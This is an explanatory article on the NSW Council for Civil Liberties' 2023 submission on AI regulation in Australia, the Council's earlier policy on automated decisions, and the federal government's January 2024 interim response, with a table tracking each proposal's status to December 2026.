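# The NSW Council for Civil Liberties' 2023 submission on AI regulation in Australia, and the government's response

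## The 2023 consultation and the council that answered it

In 2023 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper on regulating artificial intelligence (AI), "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", and took written submissions from the public for about nine weeks. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties ("the Council"), a non-government organisation in New South Wales, made a submission that reportedly asked for bans on certain high-risk uses of AI and for AI legislation based on human rights. The government replied on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, and promised an expert advisory body to help develop options for further AI safeguards, or "guardrails".

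### The discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the paper on 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched. It first set a closing date of 26 July, which most law firms' summaries still give, but later extended the deadline to 4 August. Ed Husic, the minister in charge, wrote in the launch press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, that Australia already had some safeguards and should now consider whether they were fit for purpose.

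Much of the motive for the consultation was economic. Australian organisations had been slow to adopt AI, which the department attributed largely to a lack of trust. It reasoned that better rules would increase trust and therefore adoption. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney cited a survey in its submission, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), in which only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems from government or business, and only 35% thought current safeguards were adequate.

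The department counted both simple rule-based programs and neural networks as AI. The consultation also covered automated decision-making (using a computer system to make all or a large part of a decision about a person) even where no AI was involved, so it included crude programs that refuse welfare claims. But the department excluded national security, military-specific uses, intellectual property and the effects of AI on jobs. Excluding national security removed a good part of what a civil liberties group would normally want to discuss.

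### What Australian law already covered

Australia had no statute written for AI in 2023, but a large body of existing law applied to it. Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023) quotes the department as listing "consumer, corporate, criminal, online safety, administrative, copyright, intellectual property and privacy laws". *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023) divides the statutes into general ones, such as the Privacy Act 1988, and ones for a single sector, such as the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, which covers software that works as a medical device.

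Most of this law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to conduct or harm whatever technology is involved. Davis and colleagues describe one example, the hotel-search site Trivago, which told customers it would help them find the cheapest rate for a hotel. Its ranking algorithm heavily favoured the booking sites that paid Trivago the most per click, so the cheapest offer sometimes did not appear. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled its customers, who had overpaid by A$38 million, and the company had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. The consumer regulator won the case with an ordinary rule against misleading conduct.

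Davis and colleagues wanted technology-neutral law to stay the default, except for technologies that raise unique problems, including facial recognition.

A common complaint about the existing law was that it could respond to harm from AI only after someone had suffered it. The law firm DLA Piper made this point in *AI in Australia* (2023), noting that no enforceable rules governed how developers built and released AI. The only national instrument written specifically for AI was the 2019 AI Ethics Framework, a set of eight voluntary principles.

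### The draft risk-based approach

The department attached to its paper a possible draft of a three-level, risk-based approach to regulation, in which duties increase with the risk of the use. The table condenses the wording and examples from Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

| Level | Impact | Examples | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
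| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, general customer-service chatbots | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Judging whether someone should get a loan, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, human involvement at meaningful points, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
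| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most demanding duties, including external audits |

Mellis and Thomas wrote in a companion article that the draft also required impact assessments, notices telling people that an AI system was in use, and public explanations of how the system worked.

The three definitions grade a use by how severe and lasting its effects would be, but leave out how likely those effects are. Davis and colleagues supported a risk-based approach, and thought that both severity and likelihood should count. They also wanted regulators to measure risk by a system's likely effect on rights the law already protects, including human rights, so that the meaning of "risk" would not depend on who was doing the assessment.

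The draft had no level for prohibited uses, a more important feature for a group that wants bans. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and its proposal would have outlawed uses in a top category of "unacceptable risk", including social scoring by governments (rating people on their behaviour). The law-firm alliance Ius Laboris identified this as a key difference between the two drafts. Under the Australian draft, an organisation could go ahead with a high-risk system if it met heavy requirements, including audits.

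The examples also show how loosely people used the term "high-risk" in 2023. It generally means a use of AI that could seriously harm people's safety, rights or legal position, but each document sets a different threshold. The department put surgical robots and self-driving cars in its high level. These can kill people when they fail, but hardly anyone wants to ban them. It put AI used for loan decisions and hiring one level down, in the middle. By analogy, it would probably have put a system that decides welfare claims there too, although that system's mistakes can leave a person without money for food.

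### The questions

The department asked twenty questions, which *Mind the Gap*, a note by the law firm Cornwalls, reprints in full. Seven of them, numbers 14 to 20, were about whether people supported the risk-based approach, what its limits were, what it should contain, and how it would apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models. This focus suggests the department was leaning towards that approach.

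The department asked about bans in two questions. In question 10, it asked whether the government should ban any high-risk applications or technologies completely, and what criteria it should use to identify them. In question 12, it asked how a ban on "high-risk activities (like social scoring or facial recognition technology in certain circumstances)" would affect Australia's technology sector and trade. "High-risk" here plainly refers to different uses of AI from surgical robots. The department asked no matching question about the harm to people of leaving these activities legal, though respondents could raise that under question 2, which covered risks that existing law did not address.

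A ban here means a legal rule that forbids a use outright, whatever safeguards accompany it. A moratorium is a temporary ban that lasts until stated conditions are met, such as Parliament passing an adequate law. The department listed both among its options. Italy had imposed something close to a moratorium that spring, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT until OpenAI changed how it handled users' data.

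In Question 20, the government asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory. It also asked whether the approach should apply to public bodies, private organisations or both, and to developers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system on other people, whoever built it) or both. Question 6 asked more broadly whether government and business should have different rules. Mellis and Thomas noted that Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand had set separate rules for their own public bodies, and thought it reasonable to start with government because people need to be able to trust it.

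None of the twenty questions contains the words "human rights", so respondents who wanted to discuss rights had to do so under another heading, and several did. The Australian Human Rights Commission's submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put most of its argument under the question about gaps in existing law.

### The Council

The NSW Council for Civil Liberties was founded in 1963 and is based in Sydney. Its charter commits it to protecting the rights and liberties of Australian citizens, so long as they do not infringe the rights of others, and to opposing abusive or excessive use of power by the state. It campaigns on police powers, protest, prisoners' rights, free speech and a bill of rights, and sometimes gives legal help to people whose liberties are at stake. In a 2024 letter to the Prime Minister, the Council described itself as non-political,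 non-religious and non-sectarian. It has held special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council since 2006.

Most of the council's work is writing to people in power to persuade them. In the first half of 2024 it opposed a plan to let New South Wales police search people for knives without reasonable suspicion, and argued before a state parliamentary committee that prisoners should be able to vote. It also made a submission to a federal Senate committee on lobbyists' access to Parliament House. Michelle Falstein, a lawyer on its executive, criticised the national digital identity scheme, saying it would give the federal government complete oversight of people's lives.

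As that list suggests, the Council is based in New South Wales but does not limit itself to state issues. A state group also has a practical reason to answer a federal consultation, because the federal Parliament makes the Privacy Act, social security law and much of the consumer and discrimination law that applies to someone living in Sydney, and the state government cannot change those laws. New South Wales did have its own AI Assurance Framework in 2023, but it was guidance for state agencies and did not cover banks or federal departments. The Council's counterpart in Queensland answered the same consultation.

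### No national human rights act

Australia has no national human rights act, a statute that lists people's rights and gives courts some power to check the actions of public bodies against them. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Response to Safe and Responsible AI In Australia Discussion Paper* began from this point. It called Australia "unique" in having declined to legislate human rights protections and noted the lack of human rights in the federal Constitution.

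That is somewhat too strong, because the Constitution protects a handful of rights, and by 2023 the Australian Capital Territory, Victoria and Queensland each had a human rights act. But those acts applied to state and territory bodies, not federal ones, and New South Wales had no act of its own. Australia has also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty from which the Human Rights Commission took its definition of privacy, but a person cannot sue under a treaty in Australia until Parliament has written it into a statute.

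For example, a woman in Sydney might have applied for a federal income-support payment in 2023 and been refused because an automated system mistakenly matched her with someone who earned more when it checked her application against other government records.

Her best route was administrative law, the law on how government makes decisions. She could ask the agency to reconsider the refusal and, if that failed, go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the wrong decision with the right one. She had to prove only that she qualified, not anything about the software. But such a review deals with one person's refusal at a time, and only for people who know to ask.

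Under the Privacy Act, she could have asked the agency to correct the faulty record, and complained to the privacy regulator if it refused. But the Act gave her no right to learn how an automated system had reached its decision. In 2023, such a right was still only a recommendation in the Attorney-General's Department's review of the Act.

Discrimination law applied only if the refusal was connected with a protected attribute such as race, sex or disability, and being mistaken for somebody else is not one. If the system confused people with certain family names more often than others, she might have had a case, but she would have needed evidence of the pattern and had no good way to get it. DLA Piper made the same point about a bank that uses software to decide on home loans, saying that applicants have no real ability to detect bias without a right to ask how the decision was made. Consumer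 law, which had worked well against Trivago, was of little use to her because it mainly covers how businesses treat their customers.

In July 2023, while the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on a case of this kind, Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for recovering supposed debts from welfare recipients. Davis and colleagues concluded from its report that many of the problems arose in the interaction between the technology and public servants, and that neither alone had caused the failure.

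A national human rights act might have let the woman, or a group of people like her, challenge the system itself, for example as an arbitrary interference with privacy. What the challenge could achieve would have depended on which rights Parliament listed and what remedies it attached. The tribunal would probably still have been a quicker way for her to get her own payment.

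## What the Council asked for

The text of the Council's 2023 submission could not be found. The Australian Government wrote in its interim response that it had published every non-confidential submission on the department's consultation hub, so the text is most likely to be there. Apart from the two reported requests, the submission's contents are unknown, including which uses the Council wanted to ban and how it defined high risk.

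However, the Council had already published a detailed position in its *Policy* on human rights and technology. Michelle Falstein moved the policy and Stephen Blanks seconded it at the annual general meeting of 21 October 2020. It has eleven points and covers "Digital Technology", the Council's broad term for surveillance, AI-informed decisions and other technologies that collect large amounts of data. It came two years before ChatGPT and contains nothing specific to chatbots. The Council may have changed its mind on some points by 2023, though a submission that contradicted its own policy would be surprising.

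### Why the Council wanted regulation

The Council's main worry in 2020 was privacy. It argued that privacy law had fallen behind the technology and that Australian governments had tended to let the industry regulate itself, a "drift towards self-regulation" in the words it took from a 2019 Human Rights Commission discussion paper. Farthing and Santow, who helped write that paper, later co-wrote the Human Technology Institute's submission to the 2023 consultation.

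The Council feared that people would feel unable to go about their normal business if someone was constantly watching or tracking them. A person might stay away from a protest, for example, even if no one ever misused the footage. The Council also argued that personal information becomes harder to protect once third parties hold it, and that third parties often collect it without the person's knowledge or consent. If so, compensation comes too late to undo much of the harm. This is probably the best argument for having rules in place before anyone uses a system.

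The Council was also worried about discrimination, which it described as a "feedback loop of injustice", a phrase from the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks. If a bank has long turned down applicants from a certain group, software that learns from its records will probably turn them down too, and the next version will learn from those refusals as well. The Council saw the same danger in hiring and criminal justice. It thought public debate had focused too much on privacy and discrimination, when the rights to work, justice and health were also at stake.

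*Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a 2024 Australian Senate committee report on AI, quotes Anton van den Hengel, a machine-learning professor in Adelaide, who argued that people are biased too, and that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. But a national research centre on automated decisions told the committee that controlling bias at the level of outputs had not yet proved effective, and that even the largest technology companies struggled with it.

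Van den Hengel's point also depends on someone having access to the system, and a rejected applicant cannot run thousands of test cases through a bank's software. If he is right that testing can expose bias, the case for the outside audits the Council proposed is stronger.

### Rights against automated decisions

The Council wanted to start with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. This gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Council wanted Australia to adopt the substance of this rule, along with several related protections:

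- **Notice.** Public authorities should promptly tell people when the output of an AI system has decided their case or significantly informed the decision. People should also be able to find out the purpose and legal basis of the processing.
- **Human intervention.** Anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to bring in a human at any stage.
- **Appeals.** Complaints and independent appeals should be cheap and easy enough for vulnerable people to use, and should lead to a remedy.
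- **Consent.** Consent should be express, voluntary and specific, and organisations should ask again if they change how they use the information. Even then, nobody should be able to sign away their rights under consumer law.

These rights would have helped the woman in Sydney whose income-support claim failed because a system confused her with someone else. The agency would have had to tell her that an automated system had played a part. She could then have asked for a person to review the file, and anyone who compared the records would probably have noticed that they belonged to different people.

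Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision, even if the employee approves all of them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 also has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that legislation authorises. The last exception could matter a lot in Australia, where some federal statutes already let agencies make decisions by computer. The Council's proposed right to notice was wider than Article 22 because it also covered decisions that AI had only "significantly informed".

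Putting a human in the process does not help if the rule itself is wrong. Under Robodebt, the government averaged a person's annual income across the year's fortnights. If the average differed from the fortnightly income the person had reported, the government treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. This produced false debts for people with irregular work. A public servant applying the same method by hand would have produced the same false debts.

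An independent check of the method could have exposed the error. The Council proposed making it easier to assess whether automated decisions were lawful, either by giving people access to the technical information or by using open-source AI. The Robodebt royal commission similarly recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent expert scrutiny, explain in plain language how the process worked, and give people a clear way to seek review.

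Access to code helps explain the decisions of a system like Robodebt, whose central rule fits in a sentence, but it is less useful for a neural network. An expert can have every number in the model and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular person. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, told the Senate committee in 2024 that people need an explanation they can understand, including what data the developers used and what they did about bias.

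The Council made its own submission to that Senate inquiry, number 113 in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*. According to the Parliament of Australia's chapter, the Council recommended that every public-sector use of automated decision-making involve a human, and that people affected be able to "speak to a natural person". It accepted that private companies have an interest in keeping their code, models and data confidential, but wanted a higher standard of transparency for government. It also thought administrative law might need updating so that people could check whether automated decisions were lawful and followed the principles of natural justice.

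These proposals are close to the 2020 policy, with more emphasis on government. They date from the year after the discussion paper, so they are evidence that the Council's general approach was stable, but not of what it wrote in 2023.

### A bill of rights, a regulator and a right to sue

The Council wanted more than rights over automated decisions. It called the lack of a national human rights act or charter one of the most significant gaps in protection and wanted Parliament to pass one. It also wanted Parliament to create a legislative framework for digital technology, with "clear and enforceable laws" as the main means of control. The framework would cover transparency, accountability, fairness and risk mitigation, so the Council evidently saw no conflict between protecting rights and assessing risks.

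The policy does not list the rights that the bill of rights would contain or specify whether people could enforce them against private companies. Enforcement against companies matters because Australia's state and territory human rights acts mainly bind public bodies. A federal act on the same model could help someone refused by a welfare agency, but usually not someone refused by a bank.

The Council proposed a Digital Regulatory Body with enforcement powers over government and business. Its officers could enter premises, inspect data-processing equipment, impose fines and ban an organisation from processing data. It would also audit systems regularly, and keep companies' intellectual property confidential while it checked those systems for discrimination.

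Audits could reveal problems that individual complaints miss. An auditor with access to all the records could test, for example, whether the system that refused the woman in Sydney confused some family names more often than others.

The Council also wanted the regulator to promote innovation, partly through "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products on the live market with lighter licensing rules and an exemption from legal liability. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the Council's demand that institutions be liable for the effects of their automated decisions. If a company in a sandbox wrongly refused someone a loan, that person might have no legal claim. A compensation fund, or a rule that only volunteers take part, would solve most of the problem, but the policy includes neither.

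Finally, the Council wanted a limited right to sue for serious breaches of privacy where a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, had recommended something similar in 2019 to reduce the imbalance of bargaining power between individuals and digital platforms. A right to sue would let people act without waiting for a regulator, but court cases are expensive, so it would probably be most useful to people with money or a lawyer willing to act for free.

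### From moratoria to bans

The most far-reaching proposal in the 2020 policy was a moratorium on any use of a technology that law or policy did not regulate clearly enough. The Council gave the example of facial recognition, which still had high error rates and substantial bias. It cited San Francisco's 2019 ban, a call by British members of Parliament to halt police trials of live facial recognition, and a United Nations call for a moratorium on its use at protests.

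The case for this moratorium is that, while the law catches up, it shifts the burden from the people the system misidentifies, who usually had no say in its use, to the organisations that want to use it. Those organisations have the money and the motive to press Parliament for a proper law.

But the rule is far too broad as written. It has no threshold for how serious the possible harm must be, so it could stop a harmless new use along with a dangerous one. The law on almost any new technology is unclear at first, and in 2023 one could reasonably have argued that the rule covered ChatGPT. The policy also does not specify who decides whether the law is clear enough. The Trivago case shows why this is hard, since existing law covered hotel-ranking algorithms even though no statute mentioned them. A workable version might apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the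 test in Article 22, and let the regulator decide when the law is adequate.

None of the eleven points in the Council's 2020 policy would permanently outlaw a use of AI. The regulator could ban an organisation from processing data, but only as a penalty for breaking the rules. If the Council did ask for outright bans in 2023, it went beyond that policy, perhaps because the department had asked about bans.

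A permanent ban also needs a different argument from a moratorium. Unreliable technology or inadequate law is enough to justify a moratorium, but both can improve, so the case for a ban has to show that the use would be wrong even if the technology worked well and the law was sound. The Council's points about error and bias in facial recognition are therefore good reasons for a moratorium but weak ones for a ban. Its point about surveillance supports a ban much more strongly, because a camera network is better at tracking people when it identifies everyone correctly.

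The Council did not object to every use of face-matching. In its submission on the Digital ID Bill 2023, the NSW Council for Civil Liberties endorsed putting the federal digital identity system, including its facial verification technology, into legislation. Verification compares a person's face with the photograph on their own identity record, and is usually much less intrusive than searching a crowd for a match. The Council thought the system lacked an effective legal framework, and cited recent large data breaches as a reason for urgency. It also objected to delays in redress and the lack of safeguards against discrimination. This position is consistent with its 2020 policy of accepting a technology once adequate law governed it.

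### How other groups answered

Several other groups that responded to the discussion paper also based their arguments on human rights, but they disagreed about whether Australia needed a law specifically for AI. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights organisation, wanted an enforceable federal human rights framework and thought technology-specific law was probably unnecessary. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties argued that discussion of AI in any form should focus on individual human rights.

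The consumer group CHOICE wanted AI legislation for the whole economy. Its *Submission to the DISR* proposed classifying AI uses by risk, placing legal restrictions and prohibitions on high-risk uses, and writing key consumer rights into the same law. The NSW Council's reported requests for bans and AI legislation are closer to CHOICE's position than to Electronic Frontiers Australia's.

Parliament would not have to rewrite a human rights act whenever the technology changed, but such an act alone would probably not cover most banks, employers and landlords. Discrimination and consumer law would cover some of their conduct, and an AI law could add duties such as giving notice and conducting audits. The NSW Council's 2020 policy included both a bill of rights and a specific framework, which seems the better choice for a group concerned about private companies as well as government.

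Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, took a similar position. In its submission, the group welcomed the department's new attention to governance and safeguards (Digital Rights Watch, 2023). Writing for the group in *Submission*, Floreani (2023) said that the consultation was broad and more detail would follow. In 2024 the group told the Senate committee that it wanted a federal human rights act and a separate charter of digital rights. It supported the EU's prohibition of very high-risk AI, but worried that the EU relied on companies to identify high-risk uses of generative AI themselves, which gives them a reason to play down the risk.

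The Australian Human Rights Commission chose a narrower target than the NSW Council had in 2020. It repeated its call for a moratorium on using facial recognition and other biometric technologies in decisions that might put human rights at risk, according to the security trade site sen.news. This would be much easier to apply than the Council's rule, because an organisation can usually tell whether it is using biometrics. But it would not have applied to Robodebt, which involved no biometrics.

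The Commission also wanted an AI safety commissioner, an independent office that would give guidance and help existing regulators adapt, but would not enforce the law. The Council's proposed regulator would have had powers to inspect, fine and ban. By 2024 Digital Rights Watch wanted similar powers for an AI regulator, and suggested the regulator might also order companies to retrain systems built on improperly obtained data. A commissioner who only advises would be cheaper and quicker to set up, and could work well if existing regulators had enough staff and power to act on the advice. But the commissioner could do little more than publish a warning if a new kind of harm fell outside every existing regulator's remit.

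## What the government decided in January 2024, and why

The government's main decision on 17 January 2024 was to consult again rather than change the law. The new consultation would cover "mandatory guardrails", which are binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. Low-risk uses would stay largely free of new rules. Meanwhile, the government would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated content, and take advice from a temporary group of experts.

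### What the government heard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 500 submissions and had published 448 of them by late 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and more than 200 attended roundtables. Individuals wrote over 20% of the submissions, which the department took as a sign that citizens care about safe AI. But that is only a little over a hundred people, and they chose to write in, so a survey the government cited is better evidence of public opinion. Its result, as Higgins and Pettigrove summarise it, matches the Human Technology Institute's figure of about a third of Australians satisfied with the safeguards.

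The Australian Government wrote that almost all the submissions called for government action. Respondents broadly supported a risk-based approach and agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. They disagreed about what form the law should take. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws or add guidance, while consumers and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The Council reportedly asked for AI legislation, which places it among those who wanted new laws.

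The government also recorded several objections to the risk-based approach:

- Nobody can reliably predict and measure the risks, especially those of general-purpose models.
- Fixed categories miss risks that depend on context.
- Organisations that assess themselves will underestimate the risk.
- Australia has no suitable legislation or regulator to run such a scheme.

The government adopted the risk-based approach anyway. It promised to do more work on the risk categories and to consider general-purpose models separately, but did not settle whether companies would assess their own systems. That is probably the most important of these questions in practice, because a company that rated its own product as low-risk would avoid most of the duties.

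### The reasoning

The government started from the economic concern behind the 2023 discussion paper. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) quotes the government as calling low public trust a "handbrake on business adoption". The government thought AI and automation could add A$170 billion to A$600 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030, so it believed continued distrust would be very costly.

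The government then argued that existing law does not deal adequately with the risks of AI. AI systems can make decisions at a speed and scale that was not possible before. The government thought the law did too little to prevent harm, and that remedies for harm that had already happened also needed work. Submissions identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. For example, it was unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) could be liable for misleading conduct under consumer law. It was also unclear how copyright law allows developers to use creative work to train their models.

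These two findings lead to different reforms. Parliament can resolve uncertainty in copyright or consumer law by amending those statutes, as industry groups wanted. To prevent harm before an AI system is released, it must place new duties on developers and deployers, whether in existing statutes or a new one.

The main argument for prevention is that some harm is difficult or impossible to reverse. Trivago could pay a penalty after misleading its customers, but a court cannot give back the months someone spent in prison because software wrongly predicted that they would reoffend. The government concluded that high-risk systems might need specific guardrails on their design, development, deployment and use.

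The government wanted to limit those guardrails to high-risk settings because many uses of AI need no regulatory response. Its examples were monitoring biodiversity and automating internal business processes. This is sensible, since auditing a harmless system costs money and protects nobody. But irreversibility is too narrow a test for deciding which systems are high-risk. The government can refund a false welfare debt, yet a system that issues thousands of false debts does great damage. The government's own point about scale suggests that the number of people affected should count as well.

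General-purpose models are hard to fit into this scheme because they can be used in many settings. The same chatbot can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. The government therefore said it would consider specific obligations for these models and for "frontier" models, the most capable ones. It planned to work on this with other countries because Australian companies often build their products on overseas models.

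The government said it would follow five principles: matching duties to risk, avoiding disproportionate burdens, consulting openly, being a trusted international partner, and putting people and communities "at the centre". The international principle referred to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Australia had signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

The principle about people and communities is too vague to settle disputes. A minister could cite it to justify banning police facial recognition, or to justify letting police use it to find missing children. Under the principle of openness, the government promised clear information about rights and protections, but only to people "developing, implementing or using AI". That wording leaves out people like the woman in Sydney, who did not use the system that refused her claim.

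### What it started at once

The government asked the National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes business use of AI, to write the voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. Businesses had complained that there were too many sets of AI principles and that few gave practical instructions. The standard would combine them into one practical guide. King & Wood Mallesons (2024), in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, expected it to draw at least on Australia's 2019 ethics principles and similar international and American documents.

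The department would also work with industry on whether to label or watermark AI-generated material. A watermark is a mark, often invisible, that identifies content as machine-made. The scheme would be voluntary and limited to high-risk settings, so it was unlikely to do much against deliberate deception, because people who make deepfakes to fool voters will not voluntarily label them. King & Wood Mallesons added that watermarking and detection were still imperfect, especially for text.

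The expert advisory group would help develop options for the guardrails. Submissions had urged a permanent body, which the government said it might consider later. HSF Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) pointed out that the group's remit did not expressly include updates to existing laws. This omission is odd because submissions had identified at least ten frameworks that might need updating.

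Other departments were already working on some of those laws. The government listed privacy reform, a review of the Online Safety Act, new powers against online misinformation, rules for self-driving vehicles and research on copyright. The privacy reforms included proposals, linked to the Robodebt royal commission, for more transparency in automated decisions that use personal information. These proposals would probably have helped the woman in Sydney more than anything in the safety standard, but HSF Kramer found little detail on their progress.

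The government also pointed to A$75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 Budget, announced before the consultation opened. The largest item was A$34.5 million for graduate training programs. It spent another A$21.6 million on expanding the National AI Centre and A$17 million on centres to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, but none of the three items paid for enforcement.

### What it left undecided

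The government committed to consulting on mandatory guardrails but had not firmly decided to introduce them. Near the start of its response, it wrote that it would consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, but later it wrote that it would consider "whether" they were appropriate. Its list of actions, which is the better guide to its commitments, promised only to consult on "the case for and the form of" guardrails. DLA Piper's *AI Regulation in Australia* (2024) overstates the commitment by saying that the government had confirmed it would implement AI-specific laws.

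It did describe what the guardrails might contain, under three headings:

- **Testing:** internal and external tests before and after release, continuing audits, and reporting of security weaknesses.
- **Transparency:** telling users when an AI system is in use, and public reporting on its limits and the data behind it.
- **Accountability:** named roles with responsibility for AI safety, and training for developers and deployers in certain settings.

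In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic added "possible forms of certification" to the accountability measures. Submissions had proposed two stronger accountability measures, human oversight at critical points in a decision and licences for high-risk development. The government reported both proposals but included neither in its own list. The omission of human oversight matters most for the Council, which had made human intervention central to its 2020 policy.

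The government also had not decided whether to amend existing laws or propose a dedicated AI act, and it promised to consult industry and the community before choosing. DLA Piper noted that the choice would affect how easily later governments could change the rules. It was unclear who would enforce them or when they would start.

The government also did not define "high-risk", although everything else depended on it. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the examples it gave were predicting whether a person will reoffend, judging a person's suitability for a job, and enabling a self-driving vehicle. The 2023 draft had put hiring in the middle risk level. If the new examples reflected a considered view, the government had moved towards treating decisions about people's lives as high-risk, alongside machines that can injure them. A system that refuses welfare claims would then be a strong candidate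 for guardrails.

A list of settings would still miss some dangerous uses. *Australia plans to regulate high-risk AI. Here's how to do that successfully*, an academic commentary in The Conversation, gives the example of metal knitting needles, which are harmless at home but a concern to airport security. It recommends something like the ethics review that Australian researchers complete before a study involving people, in which they identify who might be harmed, how badly and how probably, then weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. This would catch more problems than a fixed list, but organisations with harmless systems would also have to carry out a review, which the government wanted to avoid. A short screening form, with a full review only for uses that raise concerns, might be a reasonable compromise.

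### Bans, human rights and a regulator

The Australian Government neither accepted nor rejected outright bans, and it did not answer the two questions about bans that the department had asked in 2023. It mentioned bans only when summarising submissions, some of which had proposed prohibiting behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time, large-scale facial recognition. Its summary of the EU's AI Act covered the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models but left out the prohibitions. King & Wood Mallesons counted a possible ban among the unresolved questions.

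The government repeatedly said the guardrails were for "legitimate" high-risk settings, but did not explain the word. It presumably meant uses that the law does or should allow. If so, there must also be illegitimate uses, which Parliament could ban, but the government did not name any.

The government used the words "human rights" once in the body of its response, in a list of things that AI's outputs might harm, alongside social cohesion and the stability of labour markets. It did plan to make clear when AI poses high risks to "individual safety, individual rights and national security". But it proposed neither a human rights act nor a new right to challenge automated decisions.

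The government did not propose a new regulator either. The body of its response does not name the Council, though a footnote may cite the Council's submission. This omission means little, because the government named very few of the more than 500 respondents. The submissions it quoted directly, including those of UNICEF and an insurance technology group, were about AI's benefits, education or collaboration. It drew on the submission of a university research centre on automated decision-making for its diagram of possible harms.

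### How researchers and rights bodies received it

Most of the first reactions were favourable, and several included requests for more. The Australian Academy of Science liked the aim of avoiding unnecessary burdens on research (*Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step*). Geoff Webb, a professor of data science at Monash University, told Cyber Daily that the government had struck a "measured balance" between controlling risk and not stifling innovation (*Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response*, 2024).

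The Human Technology Institute also welcomed the response, but noted that the government had not yet outlined any substantive change to law or policy. It repeated its call, in UTS's *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, for a framework that upholds human rights and for an independent AI commissioner to advise government and regulators. In *Australians to get ‘guardrails’ for safe AI use*, CHOICE wanted a commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers, which is much closer to the regulator the Council had proposed in 2020.

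Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was less impressed. In *Australians are concerned about AI*, published in The Conversation, he called the response "a little light and a little late". He thought the government had identified risks such as biased facial recognition but had taken few concrete steps against them. He also wanted much more investment, and calculated that Britain had committed about twenty times as much money to AI as Australia. By his account, Australia's economy and population are about a third of Britain's, so Britain had committed about six or seven times as much relative to its size.

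Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Charles Sturt University, objected that the government was relying on the good faith of industry. She wanted mandatory watermarking and enforceable rules. Her criticism is fair for the measures that started immediately, which were all voluntary or advisory, but less fair for the plan as a whole, because the government was also considering binding duties. She also thought the government had ignored long-term threats such as job losses, which the department had excluded from the consultation from the start.

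The Australian Human Rights Commission returned to the subject in May 2024 with *Adopting AI in Australia*, a submission to the Senate inquiry. The Commission wrote that it was unclear what the government meant by "high-risk", and argued that the term should include deepfakes, particularly in pornography or when people use them to influence democratic processes. It also wanted watermarking as a priority and a human rights-centred approach to AI. Its position on legislation was fairly close to the government's. It recommended strengthening existing laws first, and passing AI-specific legislation only for risks those laws still did not cover.

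## Where the two positions part

In January 2024 the government did not fully accept or outright reject any of the Council's proposals. The table compares each proposal with the interim response and the position in early December 2026. Proposals marked "(2020)" come from the Council's 2020 policy, and the Council may not have repeated them in its submission.

| Proposal | Interim response | Position in December 2026 |
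| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban certain high-risk uses | Not addressed | No general list of bans; action promised against "nudify" and stalking tools |
| AI legislation based on human rights | Deferred | Single AI act rejected; narrower legislation planned for frontier AI and data centres |
| Moratorium where the law is unclear (2020) | Not addressed | No general moratorium |
| National bill of rights (2020) | Not addressed | Parliamentary committee in favour since May 2024, but no act |
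| Notice of automated decisions (2020) | Deferred | General disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 |
| Human intervention and cheap appeals (2020) | Not addressed | Framework for federal agencies in development |
| Audits and access to technical information (2020) | Deferred | Independent evaluation planned for frontier models |
| Liability for automated decisions (2020) | Deferred | Existing law still applies |
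| Regulator that can inspect, fine and ban (2020) | Not addressed | Regulator with penalties planned for frontier AI companies |
| Stricter consent rules (2020) | Deferred to privacy reform | Not in the 2024 privacy amendments |
| Right to sue for serious privacy breaches (2020) | Deferred to privacy reform | In force since June 2025 |

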